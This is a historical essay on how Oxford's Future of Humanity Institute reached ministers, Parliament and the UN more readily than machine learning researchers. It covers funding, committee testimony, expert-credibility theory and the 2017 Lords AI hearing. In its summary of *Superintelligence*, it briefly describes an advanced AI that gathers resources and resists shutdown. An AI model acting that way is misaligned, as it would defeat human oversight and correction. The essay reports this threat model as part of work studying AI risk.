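# Why Oxford's AI-risk philosophers were heard by policymakers more than by machine learning researchers

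## The Future of Humanity Institute and its two audiences

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and threats to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Its members did much to establish the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They also warned, earlier than most, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was among the worst of these risks. Government advisers, members of both Houses of Parliament and a United Nations committee asked to hear from them. Machine learning (ML) researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data, were slower to listen, and many never did.

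Policymakers listened to Oxford's AI-risk philosophers more than machine learning researchers did. This is odd, because one would expect specialists to judge a warning about their own technology first and policymakers to follow their judgment.

### A small group in a philosophy faculty

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine *Asterisk*, that a small part of the gift paid for FHI. *Asterisk* receives money from the foundation that later became FHI's main funder. Martin's money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which links research groups across the university. FHI belonged to both the School, which paid most of the early bills and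 supported policy work, and the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled posts and contracts.

The first grant covered three years. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's earliest hires, wrote the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He put the early staff at three salaried researchers besides the director. They worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement and took on some less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". AI became the main focus after 2009, when Bostrom began a general book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

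FHI's funding grew even faster than its staff. The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether the whole industry was relying on the same flawed catastrophe models, paid £0.9 million, and private donors gave £0.76 million. Together they provided a little over £4 million in a decade. After Bostrom's book on AI appeared in 2014, FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the same risks, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a Facebook co-founder's fortune, gave £1.6 million in 2017.

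In 2018 the same foundation promised up to £13.3 million, with £6 million up front. This was the largest donation in the Philosophy Faculty's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The funder's own record, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists a smaller award of $12,250,810, or roughly £9 million at the time. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant went unspent because the Faculty restricted hiring.

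### Two books

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks what would happen if people built an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, however pointless or harmful (the orthogonality thesis), and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown (instrumental convergence). Such a system could ruin humanity without malice, so he concludes that people need to know how to control it before they build it.

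Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers existential risks including AI, climate change, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord argues that since the atomic bomb humanity has had the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to be sure of avoiding it, and that human-made risks now far exceed natural ones such as asteroids. Ord roughly estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. The largest risk is from AI that does not share human values, which Ord puts at one in ten.

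### Who the "Oxford philosophers" were

Nine people matter most for what follows, and their training varied a good deal.

| Person | Discipline | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, with degrees that also took in mathematics, logic, AI, physics and computational neuroscience | Founder and director |
| Toby Ord | Philosophy, after computer science | Author of *The Precipice* |
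| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Early researcher and the institute's historian |
| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics and philosophy | Technical work on AI safety |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Mathematics | Witness before a Commons committee in 2016 |
| Allan Dafoe | Political science | Head of the AI governance programme from 2017 |
| Owain Evans | Philosophy by doctorate, machine learning by practice | Research on AI safety and surveys of AI researchers |
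| Michael Osborne | Machine learning | Oxford professor, co-author of a famous estimate of jobs at risk from automation |
| Michael Cohen | Engineering science, specialising in AI | Doctoral researcher and parliamentary witness |

Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom Parliament invited to speak. Six of them are in the table: Bostrom, Ord, Dafoe, Cotton-Barratt, Osborne and Cohen. The other two, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, worked on biological risk. Only Bostrom and Ord were professional philosophers. When MPs listened to FHI, they were often listening to people who weren't philosophers, including Osborne, an ML researcher.

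The label "Oxford philosophers" stuck partly for administrative reasons. Oxford claimed credit for the group's influence under Philosophy, although the staff it listed included a political scientist and an engineer. Ough reports that FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and quotes an Oxford academic from another department whose impression was that the philosophy faculty "didn't have much regard for it". The label describes the institute less well than it describes the two authors whose books made the argument.

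### What Parliament does with an outside voice

Policymakers here means ministers, their officials and advisers, members of parliaments, and the staff of international bodies. Most of their dealings with outsiders leave no public record. Select committees are the exception, so they are the best place to observe those dealings. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes recommendations. Those in the Commons mostly follow a government department. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the Lords also sets up special inquiry committees, which examine one current issue and finish within a year. The Lords committee on AI that heard Bostrom in October 2017 was one of these.

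The House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses describes how an inquiry usually runs. The committee picks a topic and publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone may send. Members and staff read the submissions and choose whom to call for oral evidence, in which witnesses answer questions in person, usually in public and on the record. They may invite someone because a submission interested them or because they see a gap in the evidence so far. They also want a variety of opinions. An invitation may therefore show only that the committee wanted to hear a certain view.

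The committee then issues a report, in which it can recommend action to the government but cannot require it. The government is supposed to reply within two months, but ministers often miss that deadline, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*.

All-party parliamentary groups look similar but have far less weight. They are informal clubs of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and they too take evidence and publish reports. King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers* warns academics not to confuse the two, because the groups have no formal status, the government has no duty to answer them, and charities or companies often supply the secretariat and sometimes write the reports. There were 543 groups before the 2024 election. The group on AI, which began work in January 2017 and cited Dafoe that autumn, shows how easily the two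 can be confused. Its brochure, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it Parliament's "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI, though every such group ends when Parliament dissolves for an election.

### What machine learning does with one

ML researchers have the conference paper, but no equivalent of the call for evidence. Journals matter most in many sciences, but careers in ML depend heavily on three annual conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference's main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, just under a quarter. By comparison, the journal track that NeurIPS announced for 2026 has 88 papers.

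Several researchers review each conference submission, the authors answer their criticisms, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". Reviewers do not see the authors' names, whereas Parliament prints a witness's name and post in the transcript. An Oxford professorship therefore helps a witness before a committee but, in principle, has no influence on a conference reviewer.

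Machine learning conferences invite new research, and reviewers have usually taken that to mean a method, an experiment or a theorem. FHI's typical work, a chain of reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, had no obvious place there for almost all of the institute's life. ICML opened its first track for position papers, which argue for a view, in 2024, the year FHI closed, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Demand was high, with nearly 700 submissions to the NeurIPS track, of which 496 went forward to full consideration (NeurIPS, 2025).

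Researchers also pick up ideas from talks, preprints, books and gossip, but nobody in the field has to reply to an outsider. A government must respond even to a committee report it dislikes, whereas an ML researcher who finds a philosopher's book unconvincing can ignore it. Silence from ML researchers may therefore mean that they considered the argument and rejected it, or that they never looked at it.

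### Standing and its signs

Standing is an audience's readiness to seek out the views of a person or organization, take them seriously and act on them. A messenger's standing can differ from how well the argument itself is received. For example, a researcher might dismiss Bostrom and later accept much the same claim from a colleague.

Nobody can observe readiness directly, but four kinds of evidence can indicate it. The easiest to count is invitations to speak at committee hearings, briefings, keynotes and company seminars, though these show little more than that someone wanted to listen.

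Citation in an official or technical document is better evidence, provided one checks which claim is being cited. In 2017 the all-party group on AI quoted Dafoe as saying that AI is both a national and an international issue, which hardly anyone would dispute. A paper that built on an FHI result, or a committee that adopted an FHI proposal no one else had submitted, would be much stronger evidence.

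Surveys can cover a whole field, so they are the best guard against mistaking the views of a few prominent critics for those of the field. But their questions are mostly about a risk or an argument, so they measure only indirectly how respondents regard the people presenting it.

Joint work takes the most effort and is probably the strongest sign of engagement. A researcher who writes a paper with someone from FHI has spent months on it and linked their professional reputation to their co-author's. But co-authors tend to be people who already agreed that the problem was worth studying.

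### Two ways the premise could be wrong

FHI's members seem to have had more standing with policymakers than with ML researchers, though how much they had with either group is open to doubt.

Policymakers may have given FHI access, in the form of invitations to brief, advise or testify, without being influenced by it. Much of the evidence for influence comes from Oxford itself. The University of Oxford's *AI*, an impact case study, describes the effects of FHI's research outside academia. It was written for the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British universities and helps to decide their funding, so the university had every reason to make generous claims. It reports, for instance, that "following testimony from Bostrom" and written evidence from FHI, the Lords committee recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI and machine learning. "Following" shows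 only that the recommendation came after the testimony. ML researchers also wanted this funding for their own reasons, so the recommendation is weak evidence that a book about the dangers of their work had influenced the committee. Other items in the case study fit FHI's concerns better, such as the same committee's recommendation that applicants for AI research grants show awareness of how their work might be misused.

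FHI may have been marginal with most ML researchers but well regarded in the few companies that mattered most. Sandberg recalls scepticism among AI practitioners "that there was any real science to AI safety", meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing severe harm from them. But Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, when the company was new. Ough recounts that Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. A DeepMind researcher wrote a paper with Armstrong in 2016, and FHI members contributed to a report with OpenAI in 2020. A few laboratory leaders and co-authors would barely affect the results of a survey of thousands of conference authors, but they had far more say than the typical author over which systems were built and how. If they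 did regard FHI more highly than most researchers did, part of the gap to be explained is within the ML field, between the heads of a few laboratories and everyone else.

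## How the institute reached ministers, Parliament and the United Nations

FHI's members usually joined a discussion that a government or parliament had already opened, on pandemics, emergency planning, weapons or jobs, and raised the dangers of AI there if they could. They rarely persuaded officials to take up a new subject. Someone with better connections often made the introduction. FHI supplied a few pages that a busy official could read, and its members were invited to speak either before or after that. The institute then listed the invitation among its credentials, which presumably helped it get the next one. Most cases show several of these steps, though few show all of them.

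### A school that asked "so what?"

Some of the pressure to seek out policymakers came from the Oxford Martin School. Under its director Ian Goldin, the School expected its institutes to do excellent research and to answer what Sandberg calls the "so what?" question, which was how that research could change the world. If they had an answer, the School would support policy outreach in any country. Philosophers rarely face this demand from their own faculty or get this help in meeting it.

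FHI got its place in the School through an introduction. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough recounts that another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told Bostrom that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom took the idea to the university's fundraisers. According to institute lore, one of the dinners where Oxford seated donors beside interesting academics then secured FHI's place, though Bostrom says there was no single turning point.

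The School also gave FHI its first intermediary with good government contacts, Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations. He ran a programme at the School that gathered about 25 people from government, business and universities for one-day seminars on problems 10 to 50 years ahead. On 21 July 2008, right after an FHI conference on global catastrophic risks, he chaired a workshop on the same subject. One participant was John Tesh, a deputy director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that planned for emergencies.

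*Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists the workshop's six recommendations for the British government on its opening pages. Participants wanted more research on the worst catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, tighter international control of highly enriched uranium, and forecasting methods such as prediction markets. None of the six concerned AI, although Bostrom had opened the day with a list of dangers that included it. A note at the back describes the staff of FHI, which was then three years old, as "frequently asked to advise governments and other public bodies".

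### Downing Street and the Chief Scientific Adviser

Bostrom visited 10 Downing Street on 12 November 2013 to advise on topics from existential risk to more effective institutions, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord also went there, to meet one of the Prime Minister's special advisers, who are political appointees. They discussed the risks of future technologies and the institutions that might manage research on them. The institute wrote that Ord's meeting took place "last week", but the post is undated. It has a lower number on the website than the post about Bostrom, so Ord probably went first, but this is weak evidence. Neither post mentions who arranged the visit or any decision that followed it.

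In 2014, seven researchers published a short policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. They included Bostrom, Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who by then ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The same year, Ord and another of the seven, Nick Beckstead, contributed a short chapter to the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport.

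The chapter suited the report Walport was already working on, which was about innovation and was titled *Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. In six pages, *Managing existential risk from emerging technology* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) covered AI, biotechnology and geoengineering and, as the Future of Humanity Institute noted, the ethics of weighing such dangers. Beckstead and Ord did not have to ask officials to worry about AI alone. However, the chapter went into the volume of evidence and case studies and committed ministers to nothing.

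Ord's biographies cited these contacts as credentials for years afterward. *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, listed the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office, the Government Office for Science, the United Nations and the World Bank among the bodies Ord had advised. Edge's *Toby Ord*, a biography on a website for scientists and writers, lists the same three British offices, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* still includes the Prime Minister's Office. These biographies are good evidence that Ord had access to policymakers but poor evidence of how much, because "advised" can mean anything from one conversation with a special adviser to several years of work.

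### Hosts abroad

FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that looks for the most effective ways to do good, jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which worked on how governments should set priorities and handle new technological risks. The project organised a workshop with Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, and FHI took part. The workshop led to a 2017 report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, which recommended rules for geoengineering research, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and wider diplomatic support for reducing existential risk. A foreign ministry could have taken up any of these recommendations without a view on superintelligence.

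In October 2015 Bostrom spoke at a United Nations side event, a meeting that a country or agency holds around the main session. The institute's accounts make this sound grander than it was. Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to "address the UN 70th General Assembly", which most readers would take to mean a speech to the assembled member states. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) names the organisers as Georgia's UN representatives and the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI. The meeting was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials. With UNICRI's support, Georgia had been the first country to draw up a national plan against these threats.

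AI came second on the programme. The Future of Humanity Institute gives the event a title that begins with national action plans against the four kinds of weapon and ends with "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence". The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke alongside Bostrom. *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015) lists Tegmark's talk as starting almost two hours into the video and Bostrom's 20 minutes later.

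Bostrom gave the delegates a serious briefing. He told them that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning that people cause them, and that most would come from future technologies. But FHI soon exaggerated the importance of the setting. Its news page *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* carried the headline "Nick Bostrom at UN 70th General Assembly" for the same event, and by 2024 the event was being described as an invitation to address the Assembly. Matheny was a different kind of contact, a former FHI researcher who had gone on to run the agency that funds advanced research for American intelligence.

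Dafoe's appearance at the European Parliament was more formal because its host, the Subcommittee on Security and Defence, was a standing part of the legislature. AI already mattered in the subcommittee's field, too. Ord's work for the UN was mostly written, and included six pages on existential risks in the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2020*, whose theme was human pressure on the planet. Ord also advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. Sandberg credits *The Precipice* with influencing UN policy, but does not name a decision that it changed.

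### What Covid-19 changed

The British government classed pandemics as a top-tier security risk in 2010 and again in 2015, according to *Biosecurity and human health*, a report by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. That committee of MPs and peers announced an inquiry into biosecurity in July 2019. Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, a group of 15 people from FHI and elsewhere, submitted *UK Government’s approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* to the inquiry. Piers Millett, another of FHI's biosecurity researchers, had spoken about pandemics to the APPG for Future Generations, an all-party group, in November 2018. FHI therefore already had access to policymakers on pandemics when COVID-19 arrived.

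The pandemic made warnings about unlikely disasters much easier to believe. *Written evidence submitted by Gregory Lewis* reminded Parliament that the national risk register had suggested an emerging infectious disease might cause "up to 100 fatalities". The pandemic had killed hundreds of times that number. Officials had known pandemics were dangerous but had badly underestimated how bad a new disease could be. FHI had spent 15 years arguing that institutions neglect the worst cases.

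FHI could also offer immediate help. Its researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which prepared analysis for officials in several governments and, by Sandberg's account, reached 10,000 users a day. Sandberg thinks the pandemic made decision-makers far more aware of global risks and that FHI's earlier work showed it was a useful partner.

In September 2020 the government was collecting evidence for the Integrated Review, its review of foreign, defence and security policy. Bostrom (2020), in *Integrated Review*, told ministers that the review and Covid-19 together gave Britain "a unique opportunity" to lead the world in preparing for extreme risks. The next month the House of Lords opened an inquiry into risk assessment and planning. According to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, its subjects included pandemics, biological threats, climate change and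 space weather.

FHI had allies on the Lords committee, though they had closer ties to Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that its founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, and a research affiliate, Des Browne, were both members of the committee. Two of the centre's staff gave oral evidence. Browne and Millett also spoke at a closed biosecurity briefing for parliamentarians, which POST, Parliament's science and technology office, wrote up. FHI's own standing is hard to separate from that of such allies.

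In this inquiry, the institute's allies may have mattered more than its own researchers. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a committee member telling the Lords that Rees's book *On the Future* had encouraged them to join the committee. When the committee took evidence on technology in January 2021, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* called the book "the starting point for any discussion", according to the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). The other witnesses that day came from Rolls-Royce and two Cambridge centres. None came from FHI, although the committee had questions about AI. The committee called two FHI researchers at other sessions, but both worked on biological risk.

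### *Future Proof* and what the government took from it

The most ambitious of the policy papers was *Future Proof*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published in June 2021. It made costed recommendations on risk management, biosecurity, AI and research policy. Angus Mercer, who ran the think tank and had once been a policy adviser in a Secretary of State's office, led the writing with Ord. Their nine co-authors included several people from FHI.

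Ord's main proposal for risk management was that government adopt the "three lines of defence" model used by banks and other companies. Government departments would manage the risks in their own areas day to day. A chief risk officer would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the arrangement and give a second opinion. Ministers could support the proposal without knowing anything about superintelligence, because it was meant to address problems most of them would recognise: urgent business crowds out unlikely disasters, attention fades after each crisis, and nobody is clearly in charge when a new one begins.

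It is easy to overstate how much the government adopted. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a 2022 brief by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists encouraging signs, including the Integrated Review's commitment to build resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events". But the government published that review in March 2021, three months before *Future Proof*. Bostrom's submission may have contributed to the commitment, as may the other submissions and a year of Covid-19.

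In July 2021, as the Cabinet Office began work on a national resilience strategy, Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of bodies like "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", and mentioned AI as one of the threats. Her choice of such a small research group suggests that she thought well of it, although she got its name slightly wrong. Her remark committed the government to studying the institute's work, but not to acting on it.

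The government came closest to FHI's view of AI in its first National AI Strategy, published in September 2021. In it, the government said for the first time that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that broadly matches or exceeds human ability but does not share human goals. Almost no other government was saying this in an official strategy. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed it in a joint statement, asked for money to support it in the coming Spending Review, and offered their institutes' help.

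The Lords committee went further than ministers on how government should be organised, calling for a Government Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Preparedness and Resilience. Ord, in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, had proposed specialist risk units across several departments, including one to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But many companies have a chief risk officer, so the committee could have got the idea for that post from many other sources.

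The 2022 brief still called for the chief risk officer, a national biosecurity centre, more technical AI expertise in government, and a national risk assessment with a longer horizon. It also noted that officials were exploring the three lines of defence. In 2008, Tickell's workshop had urged the government to study dangers 10 to 50 years away, but after thirteen years of briefings, papers and meetings, the official assessment still looked only two years ahead.

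Sandberg reports that several junior FHI researchers also went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. Staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had left FHI in 2021, later spent a few months on loan to the government's Brexit Opportunities Unit, working on AI regulation. Secondees can see a policy while officials are still drafting it, which committee witnesses seldom can. Their work leaves little public record, so its effect is hard to judge. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, eventually became the Prime Minister's AI adviser (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*).

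### Boris Johnson quotes Ord

On 22 September 2021, Boris Johnson took an argument from FHI to the UN General Assembly (Johnson 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). He began with fossils, saying that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has been around for 200,000, a fifth of that. On the scale of an 80-year human life, he said, humanity is 16, just about able to drive, and has found the key to the drinks cabinet. He quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

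Johnson was talking about climate change. Britain was about to host the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, and he spent most of the speech asking other countries for commitments on what he called coal, cars, cash and trees. He mentioned AI once, as a way for green companies to improve food production. Ord's *The Precipice*, by contrast, puts the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of its figure for AI.

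Johnson used Ord's work fairly, since the picture of humanity as a reckless teenager is about human power in general and Ord does count climate change among the risks. But Johnson had already settled on the climate policy his government was promoting, and Ord gave him a vivid image and the authority of an Oxford title to support it. Politicians often use thinkers this way, which favours a philosopher with a gift for analogy over one with a list of technical demands. The quotation shows that Ord was respectable enough for a Prime Minister to cite in front of the world's governments, but it provides very little evidence of whether anyone in Downing Street accepted the argument about AI.

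The National AI Strategy, which the government published on the same day as Johnson's speech, is better evidence on that point. Its sentence on non-aligned AI was written for specialists, while Johnson spoke to a world audience about coal and trees. He did also use the example of Covid, which had helped FHI, saying that anyone who doubted the scientists' warnings should look at it as a case of "gloomy scientists being proved right".

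### Appearances before Parliament

The table covers oral evidence to select committees by people from FHI or closely connected with it. The exact dates and posts come from Parliament's transcripts and witness lists. The two entries dated only by month come from other accounts.

| Date | Witness | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2014 | Nick Bostrom, director of Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology | Lords Digital Skills | Digital skills |
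| 24 May 2016 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, research fellow at FHI | Commons Science and Technology | Robotics and AI |
| 28 June 2016 | Michael Osborne, associate professor in machine learning at Oxford | Commons Science and Technology | Robotics and AI |
| October 2017 | Nick Bostrom | Lords Artificial Intelligence | AI |
| 2 December 2020 | Piers Millett, senior research fellow at FHI | Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning | National risk planning |
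| 3 February 2021 | Cassidy Nelson, co-lead of FHI's biosecurity group | Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning | National risk planning |
| January 2023 | Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen | Commons Science and Technology | Governance of AI |
| 24 October 2023 | Nick Bostrom, director of FHI | Commons Foreign Affairs | AI and diplomacy |

Bostrom's first appearance came in the month that *Superintelligence* was published, but the committee was probably interested in job automation rather than the book. In UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015), he appears beside a business development manager from a computing centre and a director of the government's innovation agency. He represented the programme where Osborne and the economist Carl Frey had estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, a finding that peers interested in digital skills had good reason to ask about.

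Cotton-Barratt's session in 2016 followed the usual route more closely. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists joint written evidence from FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. Cotton-Barratt then gave evidence in person alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harmful weapons. Four witnesses from engineering, computer science and the research councils made up the other panel, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016). When the committee reported that October, the Oxford Martin School (2016) publicised its academics' contribution.

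Osborne is harder to count. The June 2016 witness list in UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) does not connect Osborne with FHI, and the MPs may simply have wanted an expert on automation. By contrast, the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) names the institute beside Millett, and its *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) does the same for Nelson. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), from Bostrom's last appearance, also names the institute. The other witnesses that day were a former Swiss state secretary and two specialists in security and diplomacy.

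Parliament's records also differ from Sandberg's list of eight people it invited to present. Millett gave oral evidence but is not on the list. Ord and Lewis are on it, but the committees' records show only written evidence from them. Dafoe's best-documented contribution was to the all-party group on AI, which is not a select committee. Ord, Lewis and Dafoe may well have spoken at private briefings or informal meetings in Westminster, which would fit Sandberg's wording but leave far less to check.

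## What parliamentary committees wanted from a philosopher

Few of the MPs and peers who questioned FHI's researchers could have checked a claim about neural networks themselves. Philosophers had already studied what people in this position can reasonably do. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes a novice who must decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they contradict each other, without time to become an expert too.

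Much of what the experts say is "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims whose truth the novice cannot judge. The novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor guides because people can rehearse them. The novice can also consider the experts' credentials, how many other experts agree, who stands to gain, and who has been right before.

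Counting the experts on each side is harder than it looks. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. How far this should move the novice depends on how much likelier X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

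If Y copies whatever X thinks, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but thinks Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. If Goldman is right, the joint evidence that FHI and three other organisations sent to a Commons committee in 2016 was worth less than four separate opinions, because the four groups shared people, money and ideas.

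Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can check later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up. In 2017 nobody had a record of correct forecasts about superintelligence, so this test was no use to a committee. (*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the whole problem as Goldman sets it out.)

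### What makes research usable at Westminster

Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament*, studied how people in Parliament handle expert knowledge in practice. They surveyed or interviewed 157 people, including MPs, peers, MPs' staff and parliamentary officials. They also followed two select committees and two bills, sat in on meetings that outsiders rarely see, and analysed the evidence the committees received. Some of the team worked at POST, which helps explain their access. None of the four cases was about AI, and some survey questions were answered by a dozen MPs or fewer.

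Kenny and colleagues asked people to rank what mattered when they decided whether to read or use a piece of research. The 88 who answered put the credibility of the source first and relevance second. However, the researchers could not establish how people decided that a source was credible, and they saw little sign of anyone appraising the evidence closely. One MP said that members could be "bowled over" by figures without knowing where they came from. A Commons official remembered facing a "scarily erudite" professor and thinking "please keep it simple for me". Such an audience can recognise an Oxford chair and a bestselling book as credentials without any technical knowledge.

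MPs and parliamentary staff preferred different kinds of research. Eleven of 12 MPs said statistics were among the types they used most, and only three chose expert opinion. Among staff, 46 of 49 chose expert opinion, more than chose any other type. The staff's preference matters because they write the briefings and draft many of the questions. Kenny and colleagues add that committees usually want to hear people's opinions, and about a body of work rather than a single study. That suits someone who has written a book surveying a whole subject much better than it suits an ML researcher with one new result.

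FHI's timing was also good. Officials said research has most influence early in an inquiry, when it can shape the questions that members then ask every witness. Cotton-Barratt in 2016 and Bostrom in 2017 each appeared at the first session of an inquiry. They also had less competition from other academics than one might expect, since charities sent the committees more evidence than universities did. The University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving*, a news release about a later paper from the same study, warns that universities that do not regularly answer calls for evidence may be left out of policy discussions.

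### The Lords hearing of October 2017

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence opened its inquiry on 10 October 2017 by taking evidence from Bostrom and two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. Hall, of the University of Southampton, was co-chairing a review of AI for the government. Wooldridge was head of computer science at Oxford and had been an AI researcher for 25 years. The full exchange is in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

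The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, began by asking about the biggest opportunities and risks over the next decade. This time limit shaped much of the discussion that followed, because Bostrom's book is about machines that might take many decades to build.

| Subject | Bostrom | Hall | Wooldridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and risks | Basic research, web search, advertising, self-driving cars, surveillance, autonomous weapons | Better healthcare and new knowledge, but also biased algorithms and lost jobs | New products and services, especially in personal health |
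| Present limits | Very little reasoning, common sense or grasp of language | Nothing that mimics the brain, though machines beat people at some tasks | Systems that cannot explain their decisions, and too few trained people |
| General AI | No forecast | No forecast | No substantial progress, and not in sight |
| Jobs | AI may not be the main cause of lost jobs within ten years | Repetitive jobs will go, but technology will create more than it destroys | Losses will come, and new companies should offset them |
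| Advice to government | Learn from Canada's strategy and lead on ethics | Have a strategy and spend the money wisely | Train more people to master's and PhD level and protect start-ups |

Bostrom's answers were moderate and mostly about the near term, and he did not mention extinction or superintelligence during the session. Hall remarked that most of Bostrom's examples were "pretty negative", but a technology journalist might have given the same ones. Wooldridge was bolder than Bostrom about self-driving cars, saying that the technology was solved and that driverless vehicles on motorways within five years were "entirely plausible".

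Bostrom came closest to the theme of his book when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. Wooldridge had just advised against a general law on AI, and Bostrom agreed. But he added that it might not be too early to commit to sharing the benefits of much more powerful AI with all of humanity. He told the peers that this was not relevant to current systems and did not call for a law next year.

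Viscount Ridley, a science writer, began the longest discussion of general AI. He had noticed that Wooldridge wrote in his evidence that the field had made essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold "conversations such as we are having right now". He said all the real progress of the past decade had been on narrow tasks such as recognising faces.

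Lord Giddens, a sociologist, wondered whether the obstacle was one of logic and cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging the characters. The person gives good answers without understanding them. Searle concludes that a computer program, which also only arranges symbols, understands nothing either. Hall called the question "quite philosophical", Wooldridge thought that "Nick probably has something to say", and Clement-Jones told Bostrom to "treat this as a seminar".

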